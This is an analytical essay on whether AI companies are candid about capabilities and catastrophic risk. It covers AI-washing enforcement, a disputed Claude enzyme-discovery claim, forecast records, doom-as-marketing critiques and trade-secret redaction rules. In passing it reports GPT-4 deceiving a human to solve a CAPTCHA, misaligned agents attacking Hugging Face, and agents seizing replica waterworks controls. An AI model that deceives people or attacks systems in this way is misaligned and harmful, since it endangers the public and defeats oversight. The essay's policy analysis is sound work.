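Exaggerating what an AI can do breaches the duty of candor about catastrophic risk when the exaggerated ability could make a model dangerous, as skill at hacking, biology or automated AI research could. People need accurate information about those abilities to judge the risk. A company that inflates its score on a general-knowledge test breaches only the ordinary duty of honesty, because it wrongs its customers but hardly affects anyone's view of whether AI could kill them.

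### Puffery and fraud

American law tolerates puffery, which is praise so vague or so obviously exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. In *Vulcan Metals v. Simmons* (1918), a company that had bought the rights to make a vacuum cleaner complained that the seller had oversold it. The seller had claimed that the machine was perfect and that a child of six could use it, which Judge Learned Hand treated as ordinary sales talk. But the seller had also said that nobody had yet put the machine on the market, and Hand thought a jury should decide whether that statement of fact was fraudulent.

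Hand excused the boasts partly because the two companies dealt as equals and the buyer could examine the machine. He thought a seller had no such excuse if the buyer could reasonably rely on the seller's opinion. AI companies often lack that excuse, since outsiders can't examine an unreleased model.

Calling a new model "amazing" is puffery, but reporting its test score is a factual claim. Anthropic's claim that Claude 3 Opus showed "near-human levels of comprehension" falls between the two. Fraud usually requires a false statement about something important, made knowingly or recklessly, but regulators can punish some false claims without proving all of that.

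Regulators have acted against such exaggeration mainly at small companies. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia had told clients that its AI used their data to predict which companies were about to succeed, when it had no such system, and paid a $225,000 penalty. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser, and paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the SEC's findings. Exaggerating a company's use of AI is now common enough to have a name, "AI washing". CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* lists it, along with inflated valuations, among the signs of a bubble.

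That September the FTC accused DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the product's limits. This case is the more useful precedent for frontier developers because the FTC objected to the lack of testing rather than to a deliberate lie.

None of these penalties would trouble a company the size of OpenAI. The cases also concerned claims about what products could already do. Regulators would find it much harder to punish an executive for predicting that AI will cure cancer by 2030, unless they could show that he didn't believe it.

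### The CRISPR-like discovery

Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defense system that scientists adapted into a gene-editing tool.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to run for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search covered a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters and took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions. The agents found about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme and wrote 19 reports for people to review. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside an unusual reverse transcriptase in a virus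 that infects bacteria. CRISPR systems have a similar row, which holds the guides that direct CRISPR enzymes to their targets. Anthropic did not know what the new system does and had not shown that its enzyme is active.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its findings but had shared some with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), drawing on *New York Times* reporting. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its molecular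 biologists had no access to them.

Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) recounts that Mestre later told CNN the two teams had "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he couldn't show that it had. He thought it more plausible that people and earlier research had guided the search more than "autonomous discovery" implied.

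Anthropic's denial about the transcripts is specific, and nobody has produced evidence against it. Its answer on priority is also reasonable, because scientists usually give credit to whoever publishes first. But "novel" may have been too strong. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the *Times* that "many of us know about these systems".

Anthropic's description of Claude's independence is harder to defend. The company wrote in the announcement that its scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". But its technical report describes two phases, as Bot Mutiny pointed out. The search ran without human intervention, but afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei was more accurate when he wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University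 of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists.

Some biologists also disputed that this was a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a viral post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The comparison with CRISPR was accurate about the layout of the DNA, but most people have heard of CRISPR because it edits genes, and nobody has shown that the new system can do that. Anthropic did say that the function was unknown, so careful readers could discount the comparison.

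On balance, Anthropic reported a real and interesting result but understated how much its scientists had contributed. This matters for safety as well as for scientific credit. If agents can find unknown molecular machinery from a single instruction, a malicious person with little training might use them to find something harmful, but that person would get much less help if the work still needs several senior biologists. The search apparently ran unaided, so the worry is partly justified, but a regulator judging the danger would need to know exactly where the human work began.

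### Bold forecasts that came true

Many claims that sounded like hype have turned out to be roughly right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The groups that underestimated progress the most were the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

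The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd wrote that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among the few to predict this kind of progress, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd was more bullish about AI than most people, but he had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

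Todd's conclusion seems to conflict with the Ledger's one success in five because the two measure different things. The Ledger counts a forecast that comes true eight months late as a failure, whereas Todd considers how late it was. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) applied an approach like Todd's to their own scenario, which many people had thought wildly aggressive. By July 2026 they estimated that measurable progress was at about 75% of the pace they had predicted. At that rate, something they expected to take a year would take 16 months.

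Todd's record has limits. Anyone who always predicts rapid progress will do well over 18 months of rapid progress. The leaders also seem to have been right mostly about what models can do. Todd found no large effects on employment or economic output so far, so a forecast that AI would soon transform most people's jobs would have done much worse.

A forecast can come true and still have been dishonest. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 30% chance that his company's model will prove a famous conjecture within a year, but he tells investors that it definitely will. If the model succeeds, his forecast was right, but he still lied about how sure he was. A rival who believed the chance was 30% and said so would have been honest whether or not the model succeeded. If the executive makes ten promises like this, he can expect about three to come true, and he can advertise those three.

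An honest forecaster also needs good reasons. Stanford HAI warned in 2025 that a model could solve Olympiad problems without having an expert's mathematical ability. A year later AI was solving important open problems, but the warning was still correct, because the Olympiad results alone had not shown that AI could do this. Company leaders may have had better evidence than the public, since they see unreleased models. If so, they should have explained what they had seen, as far as they safely could, because outsiders otherwise have no way to tell an informed forecast from a sales pitch.

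### Is understatement worse?

Understating a dangerous ability is usually a worse fault than exaggerating it. A company that wrongly says its model can help make a pathogen may spend money on unnecessary safeguards and keep a useful tool from honest researchers, but one that wrongly says its model can't may release it without the safeguards it needs.

Chan thought OpenAI had made the second mistake. The company had tested whether GPT-4 helped experts and students plan a biological attack, dividing the task into five stages, from choosing an idea to releasing the agent. Experts with access to GPT-4 did better at every stage, and Chan wrote that their combined improvement was statistically significant. But OpenAI treated the stages as five separate tests, applied a correction that made the threshold for significance five times stricter, and reported no significant effect.

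The correction makes sense for unrelated tests, because five of them, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have about a 23% chance of producing at least one. But an attacker has to complete all five stages, so Chan argued that OpenAI was really asking one question. A strict standard of proof is sensible when a company wants to show that its product works, but it makes a danger easier to miss when the company is looking for one.

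Todd's results add another reason to worry about understatement. Most people already expect too little of AI, so a company that plays down a new ability reinforces their mistake. But exaggerating a danger can also do harm. It can push rivals to hurry, and it helps critics argue that talk of doom is marketing. After several false alarms, people may ignore a real warning.

A company may be tempted to exaggerate a model's abilities to customers and understate them to regulators. Outsiders can check for this by comparing its launch announcements with its risk reports. If a company advertises that a model can make scientific discoveries almost unaided, but reports that it would be little help to someone making a biological weapon, the company should explain how both can be true.

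## Is it candid or self-serving to warn of catastrophe while building the technology?

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate most when they talk about danger. In September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, was then preparing to sell shares to the public. A warning from a company in that position could be candor, salesmanship or both.

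### Fear as a sales pitch

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of catastrophe help to sell AI, whether or not the people giving them intend it. In Serazio's view, the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. An AI that could do that would also seem able to handle routine work such as answering emails.

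As a sales pitch, warnings of catastrophe may work best on investors. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) recounts a discussion among editors at TechCrunch, a technology news site. One of them, Kirsten Korosec, suggested that the market might value a company more highly the more dangerous its models seem, although a grave risk would normally lower its value.

The historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and changes only the tone, from hopeful to frightened. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, applied the term to the companies' own staff, complaining that journalists repeated estimates of a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of extinction without asking for evidence. This was true of many interviews. He also wrote that there was no evidence of AI improving itself, but Anthropic had published some in June.

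The companies' paid advertising counts against the simplest version of this theory. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. The ads he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. If fear sold chatbots to the public, the companies would presumably use it in their commercials.

### Changing the subject

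Another suspicion is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, begins with a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies delay regulation by talking about the future instead.

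In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the EU was negotiating its AI Act. American and European policy papers from 2016 and 2021 had not mentioned societal collapse as a risk of AI. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, was repeating the words of that year's extinction statement and praising the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives more likely noticed that the message worked than planned this at a secret meeting.

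His theory that executives talked about extinction to avoid regulation in Europe fits the timing better than the outcome. The AI Act passed, with strict duties for the most powerful models, so if that was their aim, they largely failed. Their warnings may still have drawn attention away from other subjects. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, considers the companies' damage to the environment the greater threat, and a sincere warning about extinction can distract from that damage as easily as an insincere one.

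### Writing the rules

In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode accuses executives of trying to "scare lawmakers into passing regulation they get to write". Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Safety rules can favor large companies because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A rule that costs every developer $20 million a year would barely affect a company with $60 billion in revenue, but would put a start-up with $10 million out of business.

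Existing rules don't fit very well with the claim that AI companies want regulation as a barrier to their rivals. California's SB 53 places most of its duties on large developers and largely spares start-ups. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed a stricter California bill, which the governor vetoed. We might expect companies that wanted to shut out rivals to have supported that bill, unless they thought they could get a version that suited them better later.

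Export controls are a better example for Bode. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had campaigned for controls on chips as well as for transparency laws, and chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposes that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. He writes that they could do this "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This proposal is also convenient for Anthropic, because a company that leads when everyone slows down is likely to keep its lead, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the leader was Anthropic.

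But almost any coordinated slowdown would help whoever was ahead, even one that prevented a catastrophe. Anthropic's interest in the plan is a good reason for someone else to write the details, but it does little to show that the danger is invented.

### Evidence that they mean it

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) defends the companies' sincerity by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation and no shares to sell. More than half of all respondents thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The survey shows that the fear is common outside the companies, though an executive could still exploit a fear that other people sincerely hold.

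Alexander next argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Altman published his blog post about the threat to humanity in February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI was formally founded. A skeptic could answer that OpenAI presented itself as a safer place to develop AI, so the warning helped it attract staff and money. That answer works less well for Musk, who had been warning about AI for years before he started xAI in 2023.

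For years, the leaders of the largest technology companies mostly played down the danger of AI, though we would expect them to talk about extinction often if it were good for business. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI that rivals people in all areas. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips and has perhaps gained more than any other from the AI boom, told a *New Yorker* writer that year that AI was no different from how microwaves work. These men chose to make AI sound safe, even though they had as much reason as Altman or Amodei to make it sound powerful.

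These remarks are several years old, and a start-up needs attention more than Microsoft does. Still, the remarks are hard to reconcile with an industry-wide plot. At the leading developers, the warnings came mainly from people who had long worried about AI, which suggests that they spoke at least partly out of worry.

### Sincere and profitable

A fireworks manufacturer can print "extremely powerful, stand 25 meters back" on a box, believe the warning, and sell more fireworks because of it. Spectators need to know whether 25 meters is far enough, not whether the manufacturer cares about them.

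Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase in May. That figure is both a warning to legislators that people may be losing their part in AI development and a strong advertisement for Claude to the heads of software companies. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that Anthropic published the paper days after filing confidentially to go public, and that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing".

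A speaker's motive doesn't determine whether a warning is candid. A cynical marketing department that publishes accurate test results does far more to help people judge the risk than a terrified researcher who says only that AI could kill everyone. Motive matters when nobody can check the facts, because people then have to decide how far to trust the speaker. Even then, it is more useful to look at what outsiders can observe: how specific the warning is, whether the speaker tells everyone the same thing, what the speaker gives up by making it, and whether the speaker acts on it.

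### Is the warning specific?

The 2023 statement on extinction was too vague to be proven wrong. Amodei's September warning about agents taking over the internet is much more specific, so experts can dispute each step of his argument. He names a period of 6 to 12 months, a method (a botnet, or network of hijacked computers) and damage that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He bases the warning on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and argues that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe.

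A specific warning can still leave out the most important detail. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how the model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) by pretending to have poor eyesight. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), the card left out the testers' prompts and interventions. Readers learned that the model had deceived someone, but couldn't tell how much of the deception it had come up with on its own.

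Anthropic's June report was more careful about this. It said that a Claude model had suggested a better next step than a human researcher 64% of the time, but disclosed that Anthropic had selected 129 moments when the human's choice was poor. When the humans had chosen well, Claude's suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* quotes Gary Marcus calling the report a "bait and switch" because it showed people coding faster with AI rather than AI improving itself. However, Anthropic had written that full self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

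### Does everyone hear the same thing?

An executive who tells voters that AI could kill them and tells customers that it is under control is misleading somebody. Anthropic's chief executive gave a forecast with a date attached in an essay, while the company's prospectus said that "concerns have been raised". The statements are consistent, but investors got the weaker one in the document they could sue over.

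Warnings that change over time are harder to interpret. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI didn't mention extinction. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, observed that by April 2026 Altman and his peers had moved on to warning about jobs. Five months later, Axios reported that he was warning of a frightening and uncontrollable phase. He may have changed his mind each time as the evidence changed, but he would be easier to believe if he had explained why.

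Amodei had earlier called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", which is close to the opposite of his September position. In the new essay, he explains that his position changed because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do.

### What does the warning cost?

The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* argues that publishing safety research and calling for international coordination require no sacrifice, and that a company shows its real commitments by launching models and filing to go public. This is a little too harsh, because the warnings can also hurt the companies. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) answered Amodei's essay by calling him perhaps "the most annoying CEO in the country", which doesn't help Anthropic when it needs allies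 in a Republican administration. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) reports that bankers wanted the frightening talk toned down before the share sales, so they evidently didn't regard it as free advertising. Plaintiffs have since quoted the warnings in court.

Costs that a company chooses to bear are better evidence of candor than bad press. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of what it could do. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites this announcement as an example of executives using danger to fend off regulators, and it did get attention. But Anthropic also gave up sales, and other people could check its claim. Anthropic says the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in its first weeks of use, and the owners of that software would know if the flaws weren't real.

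Individuals can sacrifice more to give a warning than companies do. One TechCrunch editor thought Jacob Coxon was more credible than the executives because he had resigned. Another, Sean O'Kane, doubted that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack were publicity, because they made the companies appear not to fully understand their own models.

### Does the conduct fit?

Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a pause on training more powerful models. He had incorporated xAI earlier that month, and he launched it publicly in July. Kayser-Bril notes that none of the executives who signed the letter did what it asked. A person can support a general pause without pausing alone, but starting a new competitor goes well beyond declining to pause alone.

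Amodei's record is mixed. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remarked that Amodei was very concerned, but not concerned enough to delay the share sale. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had dropped its promise to keep its own risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. But Anthropic says it delayed the early training of a recent model for security work, and in the September essay it committed, without waiting for anyone else, to giving outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as employees.

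Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right that evaluators without that power can't make Anthropic stop. But they could still report that it had broken its word, which would hurt a company that markets itself as careful.

### Does sincerity make the conduct worse?

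Proving that the warnings are sincere may not help the companies. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report saying that its F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames, and that nothing can be done while "less cautious" manufacturers exist. He calls this style of publicity "doom trolling." If the companies believe what they say, he argues, the only moral response is to stop immediately and use everything they have to stop the others; otherwise, they are frightening millions of people to make a few shareholders richer.

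Newport wrote that in June. In September, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks said publicly that Anthropic's staff really believed it. This didn't reassure Newport, who compared them in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* to people building a weapon of mass destruction that they probably couldn't keep from going off by accident.

Newport has a point about blame. A driver who knows his brakes are failing and keeps driving is worse than one who has no idea. A company that warns the public reveals that it knows the danger, but its conduct is worse because it knows, not because it gave the warning. One reader of Newport's first essay mentioned the fossil fuel companies, which knew their products were dangerous and hid it. If an AI company responded to Newport by going quiet and continuing to build, it would be just as dangerous as before and the public would know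 less. His suggestion that companies affirm they have "no intention" of causing existential damage would not help either, since nobody thinks they intend it.

Newport doubts that today's kind of AI agent can become superintelligent. He thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools, few safeguards and days of unsupervised running time, and that companies could stop developing these with almost no loss of revenue. Companies could probably do without some of the hacking tools, but they would lose more revenue by giving up long unsupervised work, because it is much of what customers now want from agents.

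The companies' main reply is that a careful developer is better than a careless one. Anthropic wrote in June that it could immediately pause on its own, but that this would mostly change which developer was ahead. If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone might be less safe.

This reply depends on how much a careful company's presence speeds up the race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company is first to build superintelligence and 20% if a careless one is. If the careful company stays in the race and has a 40% chance of being first, the total risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%. If it quits, the risk is 20%, so staying reduces the risk by four percentage points. But having another well-funded competitor also makes everyone hurry. If this raises both risks by a quarter, to 12.5% and 25%, the total risk with the careful company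 in the race is 20%, the same as if it had quit.

So the reply can be correct, but a company can't establish it just by being more careful than its rivals. It also has to show that it isn't speeding them up and that they would carry on without it. The second claim looks weaker now that OpenAI has said it paused training its most capable models, and Altman and Musk have both welcomed Amodei's proposal. Rivals willing to discuss slowing down may not be reckless enough for the reply to hold, although Chinese developers could still decline to join.

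### Why build it at all?

A company that relies on the careful-developer argument ought to make it openly. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 online essay, proposed wording for such a statement. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The company would say that what it is building is very dangerous and could cause human extinction, and that it wishes it didn't have to build it. It would then name the situation that leads it to build anyway, such as a less careful rival or competition from China, and list observations that would make it strongly consider stopping.

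Commenters worried that candor would lose a company customers. If OpenAI announced a 10% chance of killing a billion people while Meta called such talk fearmongering, business customers might prefer Meta. One commenter suggested that the companies publish their statements simultaneously. Another replied that Amodei had already given a figure of around 25% without any obvious loss of customers, and Anthropic's growth since then supports that reply.

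Anthropic has come fairly close to the proposed statement. In June it wrote that slowing AI down would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively, and that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic thus stated a condition, but it predicted that it would slow or pause rather than promising to. It named no discovery about its own models that would make it stop alone. It also wrote that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but it didn't propose answers.

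Saying that a company would join a pause is also different from asking for one. A senator who hears from a chief executive that AI is very risky may conclude that the company has the risk under control, since it is still building. That conclusion would be much harder to draw from "please stop all of us, including me". According to one commenter on the 2023 essay, Connor Leahy has said that the heads of the leading companies all told him something close to the essay's proposed statement. That account is third-hand, and the statement does not ask for a general halt. Any company head who would prefer a general halt should say so to the people who could order it.

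Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he gives reasons for building AI that would still apply if the race ended. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He also fears leaving the technology to authoritarian governments. A treaty that stopped everyone would remove Anthropic's reason to continue if it builds mainly because others would. But if it builds mainly for the cures, it might oppose the treaty, and legislators would want to know that before they negotiated one.

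## When may a company keep knowledge of a hazard secret?

A company that explains why it is building a dangerous technology may still have reasons not to publish everything it knows about the danger. Some information would help its competitors, and some would help people who want to cause harm. These reasons justify different kinds of secrecy, but readers often can't tell which one explains a blacked-out paragraph.

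### What makes something a trade secret

A trade secret is business information that a company keeps from its competitors, such as the recipe for Coca-Cola. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, writes that US law generally requires the information to be not already public, guarded by the company, and commercially valuable because it is secret.

A patent gives an inventor about 20 years of protection in return for publishing the invention, while a trade secret lasts as long as the company can keep it. The law forbids competitors from stealing the secret or bribing someone for it, but they may use it if they discover it independently or work it out by taking the product apart.

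The main reason for this protection, given by Kronman, is that people invest less in finding things out if they can't profit from what they learn. Without legal protection, a developer would also share less with its own staff and suppliers, since any of them could take its methods to a rival.

Almost any information inside an AI company could qualify as a trade secret. Hattingh's examples include training data, research ideas and knowledge of what doesn't work. Even the fact that a developer has achieved a capability could qualify, if the developer has kept it quiet and rivals would gain from knowing. On that reading, a company could claim ownership of the fact that its model can design a virus.

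### The recipe and the danger

Chemical companies made similar claims long before AI companies did, and Congress limited those claims. In December 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Local doctors didn't know what the gas was or how to treat it. Two years later Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires American companies to report the hazardous chemicals they store and release.

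Under *Title 42 § 11042* of the U.S. Code, a company may withhold only the specific identity of a chemical from these reports as a trade secret. It must name the chemical's general class, explain why the identity is a trade secret, and send the full version to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It must also show, among other things, that disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm and that rivals could not readily identify the chemical by reverse engineering. Anyone may petition the EPA to release the name. The act originally set a penalty of $25,000 for a frivolous trade secret claim.

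Even when a company keeps a chemical's name secret, officials must tell anyone who asks how the chemical can harm people's health. In an emergency, a doctor or nurse treating an exposed patient gets the name immediately and can sign a confidentiality agreement later. Companies can't claim a trade secret when they report an accidental release, according to EPA's *EPCRA Section 322* (2022).

The Toxic Substances Control Act, a broader law on chemicals, makes a similar distinction. The U.S. Code's *Title 15 § 2613* lets the EPA disclose health and safety studies of chemicals on the market, but not the parts that reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions of a mixture. The EPA must disclose even those parts, whatever the cost to the company, if it decides that people need them for protection against an unreasonable risk.

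Even for chemicals, the line between a hazard and a trade secret is not always clear. If a study finds that a substance causes liver cancer, the substance's name could count as part of the danger or part of the recipe. Duvall (2018), in *CBI in TSCA Health and Safety Studies*, argued that Congress meant the Toxic Substances Control Act to protect secret names even in safety studies. The environmental law group Earthjustice (2012) read the same act as protecting only processes and proportions. An industry body quoted in EWG's *More Secret Chemicals* said that a chemical's identity "is not an essential element" of a safety study. A factory worker would probably disagree, because she needs the name to find out whether she handles the substance.

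The U.S. Supreme Court considered the companies' constitutional argument in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it gave the EPA when registering its pesticides. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to release such data to the public, though not to multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

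The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. But whether disclosure was a taking depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. From October 1972 to September 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so releasing trade secrets submitted in that period would be a taking, and Monsanto could claim compensation. Before then the government made no such promise, and afterwards Monsanto knew the disclosure terms and could choose whether to apply. The Court therefore left the disclosure rules in force.

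The trial judge thought that the public needed nothing beyond the EPA's decision to approve a pesticide. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that disclosure "can provide an effective check on the decisionmaking processes of EPA". The same reasoning is a good argument against telling only a regulator about the dangers of AI.

### Does the line hold for AI?

Under these laws, a company may generally keep secret how it makes a product, but not the product's dangers. A chemist can report that a compound causes cancer without explaining how to make it cheaply. An AI test result can be much harder to disclose without revealing the method that produced it.

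Suppose a developer finds that its model can design a dangerous virus, but only when 500 copies work together using a new method of coordination. The same method makes the model far better at writing software. Readers can't judge the danger without knowing something about the method, such as what it costs and whether a customer could discover it by accident, but this information would also be valuable to competitors. Hattingh describes a related problem, in which a developer invents an efficient safety test that any rival could copy if it knew the basic idea. The developer could redact the whole procedure and still comply with the disclosure laws then under discussion.

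Even so, under the chemical rule the developer can tell the public most of what it needs to know. It can disclose that the model can design the virus, that doing so takes an expensive technique customers don't have, and that outside biologists have checked the design. It can give the technique itself to a regulator or an independent tester, much as a chemical company gives a chemical's name to a doctor. Under the same rule, the developer couldn't hide the capability just because rivals would like to know about it.

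Companies could also publish a good deal without revealing anything sensitive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, argued that AI companies can still become more open without sacrificing anything else. Publishing a fact does little harm if competitors already know it. More sensitive facts can go to the government if it keeps them secure. Companies have also produced much of this information for their own use, so reporting it is fairly cheap.

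The case for more disclosure relied partly on a 2024 index of how open the major developers were. On average, they scored 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models once in use. Those scores are old, and companies have published more since. Nothing suggests that doing so ruined any of them.

In a more recent example, OpenAI published some internal measures of its models' training for the first time on 22 November 2026. According to *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 央广网, they show how well each model predicts text, with lower scores being better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and models began to make breakthroughs in mathematics and cybersecurity once the score fell below 0.8. Sam Altman said he hoped the industry could agree on common limits. OpenAI had a reason to publish because it wanted others to base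 safety standards on the measure, which suggests that a company's view of what it must keep secret can change when openness serves its plans.

Still, companies should publish more than the information they can easily release. CDT, a civil liberties group that commented on a draft of the California report, thought that rating a model's risk "low" or "medium" was of little use by itself. It wanted enough scientific detail for independent experts to criticize and repeat the tests. That is a sensible standard for most tests, but the detail it requires is also the most likely to include trade secrets or dangerous information.

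### Who checks a redaction?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets frontier developers redact the safety documents they must publish, but only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

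SB 53's redaction rule is weaker than the rule for chemicals. A chemical company has to send the EPA the information it withheld, and any member of the public can challenge the secrecy claim. Under SB 53, a California developer keeps the full version itself, and the law creates no procedure for anyone to contest the redaction. If a company blacks out four pages of its testing methods and labels them "trade secret", readers can't tell whether it is protecting a clever technique or hiding a weak test.

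Honest companies may find the rule difficult too. Martinez notes that a developer may hold other companies' secrets under confidentiality agreements, and that it is unclear how much of that material the developer is allowed to redact.

Hattingh proposed two changes to the bill shortly before the governor signed it. Companies could not redact a trade secret that the public needed in order to be "reasonably" informed about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could review and challenge redactions. The final law contains neither change. The first has some precedent in California, where a law on public resources already excludes some health and safety data from trade secrecy.

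He also worried that the omission could become harder to correct. Under *Monsanto*, companies may be entitled to compensation if the government discloses their information after leading them to expect secrecy. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and blocked a state law on publishing cigarette ingredients. No government had explicitly promised the tobacco companies secrecy, but the court thought they had reason to expect it from American legal tradition. AI companies might make the same argument after a decade of unchallenged redactions.

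This worry is reasonable, though *Monsanto* partly eases it. The Court thought that a company in an industry under close public scrutiny should expect disclosure rules to change, unless the government had expressly promised otherwise. SB 53 allows redactions but contains no promise that the rules will stay the same.

### When the truth is dangerous

Some information would be dangerous to publish even if no company profited from it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom's categories of these hazards help show how much a company needs to withhold.

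In the earlier example, a developer's AI agents took over the chemical feeds in three of eight replica waterworks. The exact commands they used are what Bostrom calls a data hazard, because an attacker could copy them. The general approach may be an idea hazard, since a skilled attacker who knows that it works can figure out the details. Even if every part of the attack has already been published, announcing that waterworks are the easiest target creates an attention hazard, because it saves attackers the trouble of searching.

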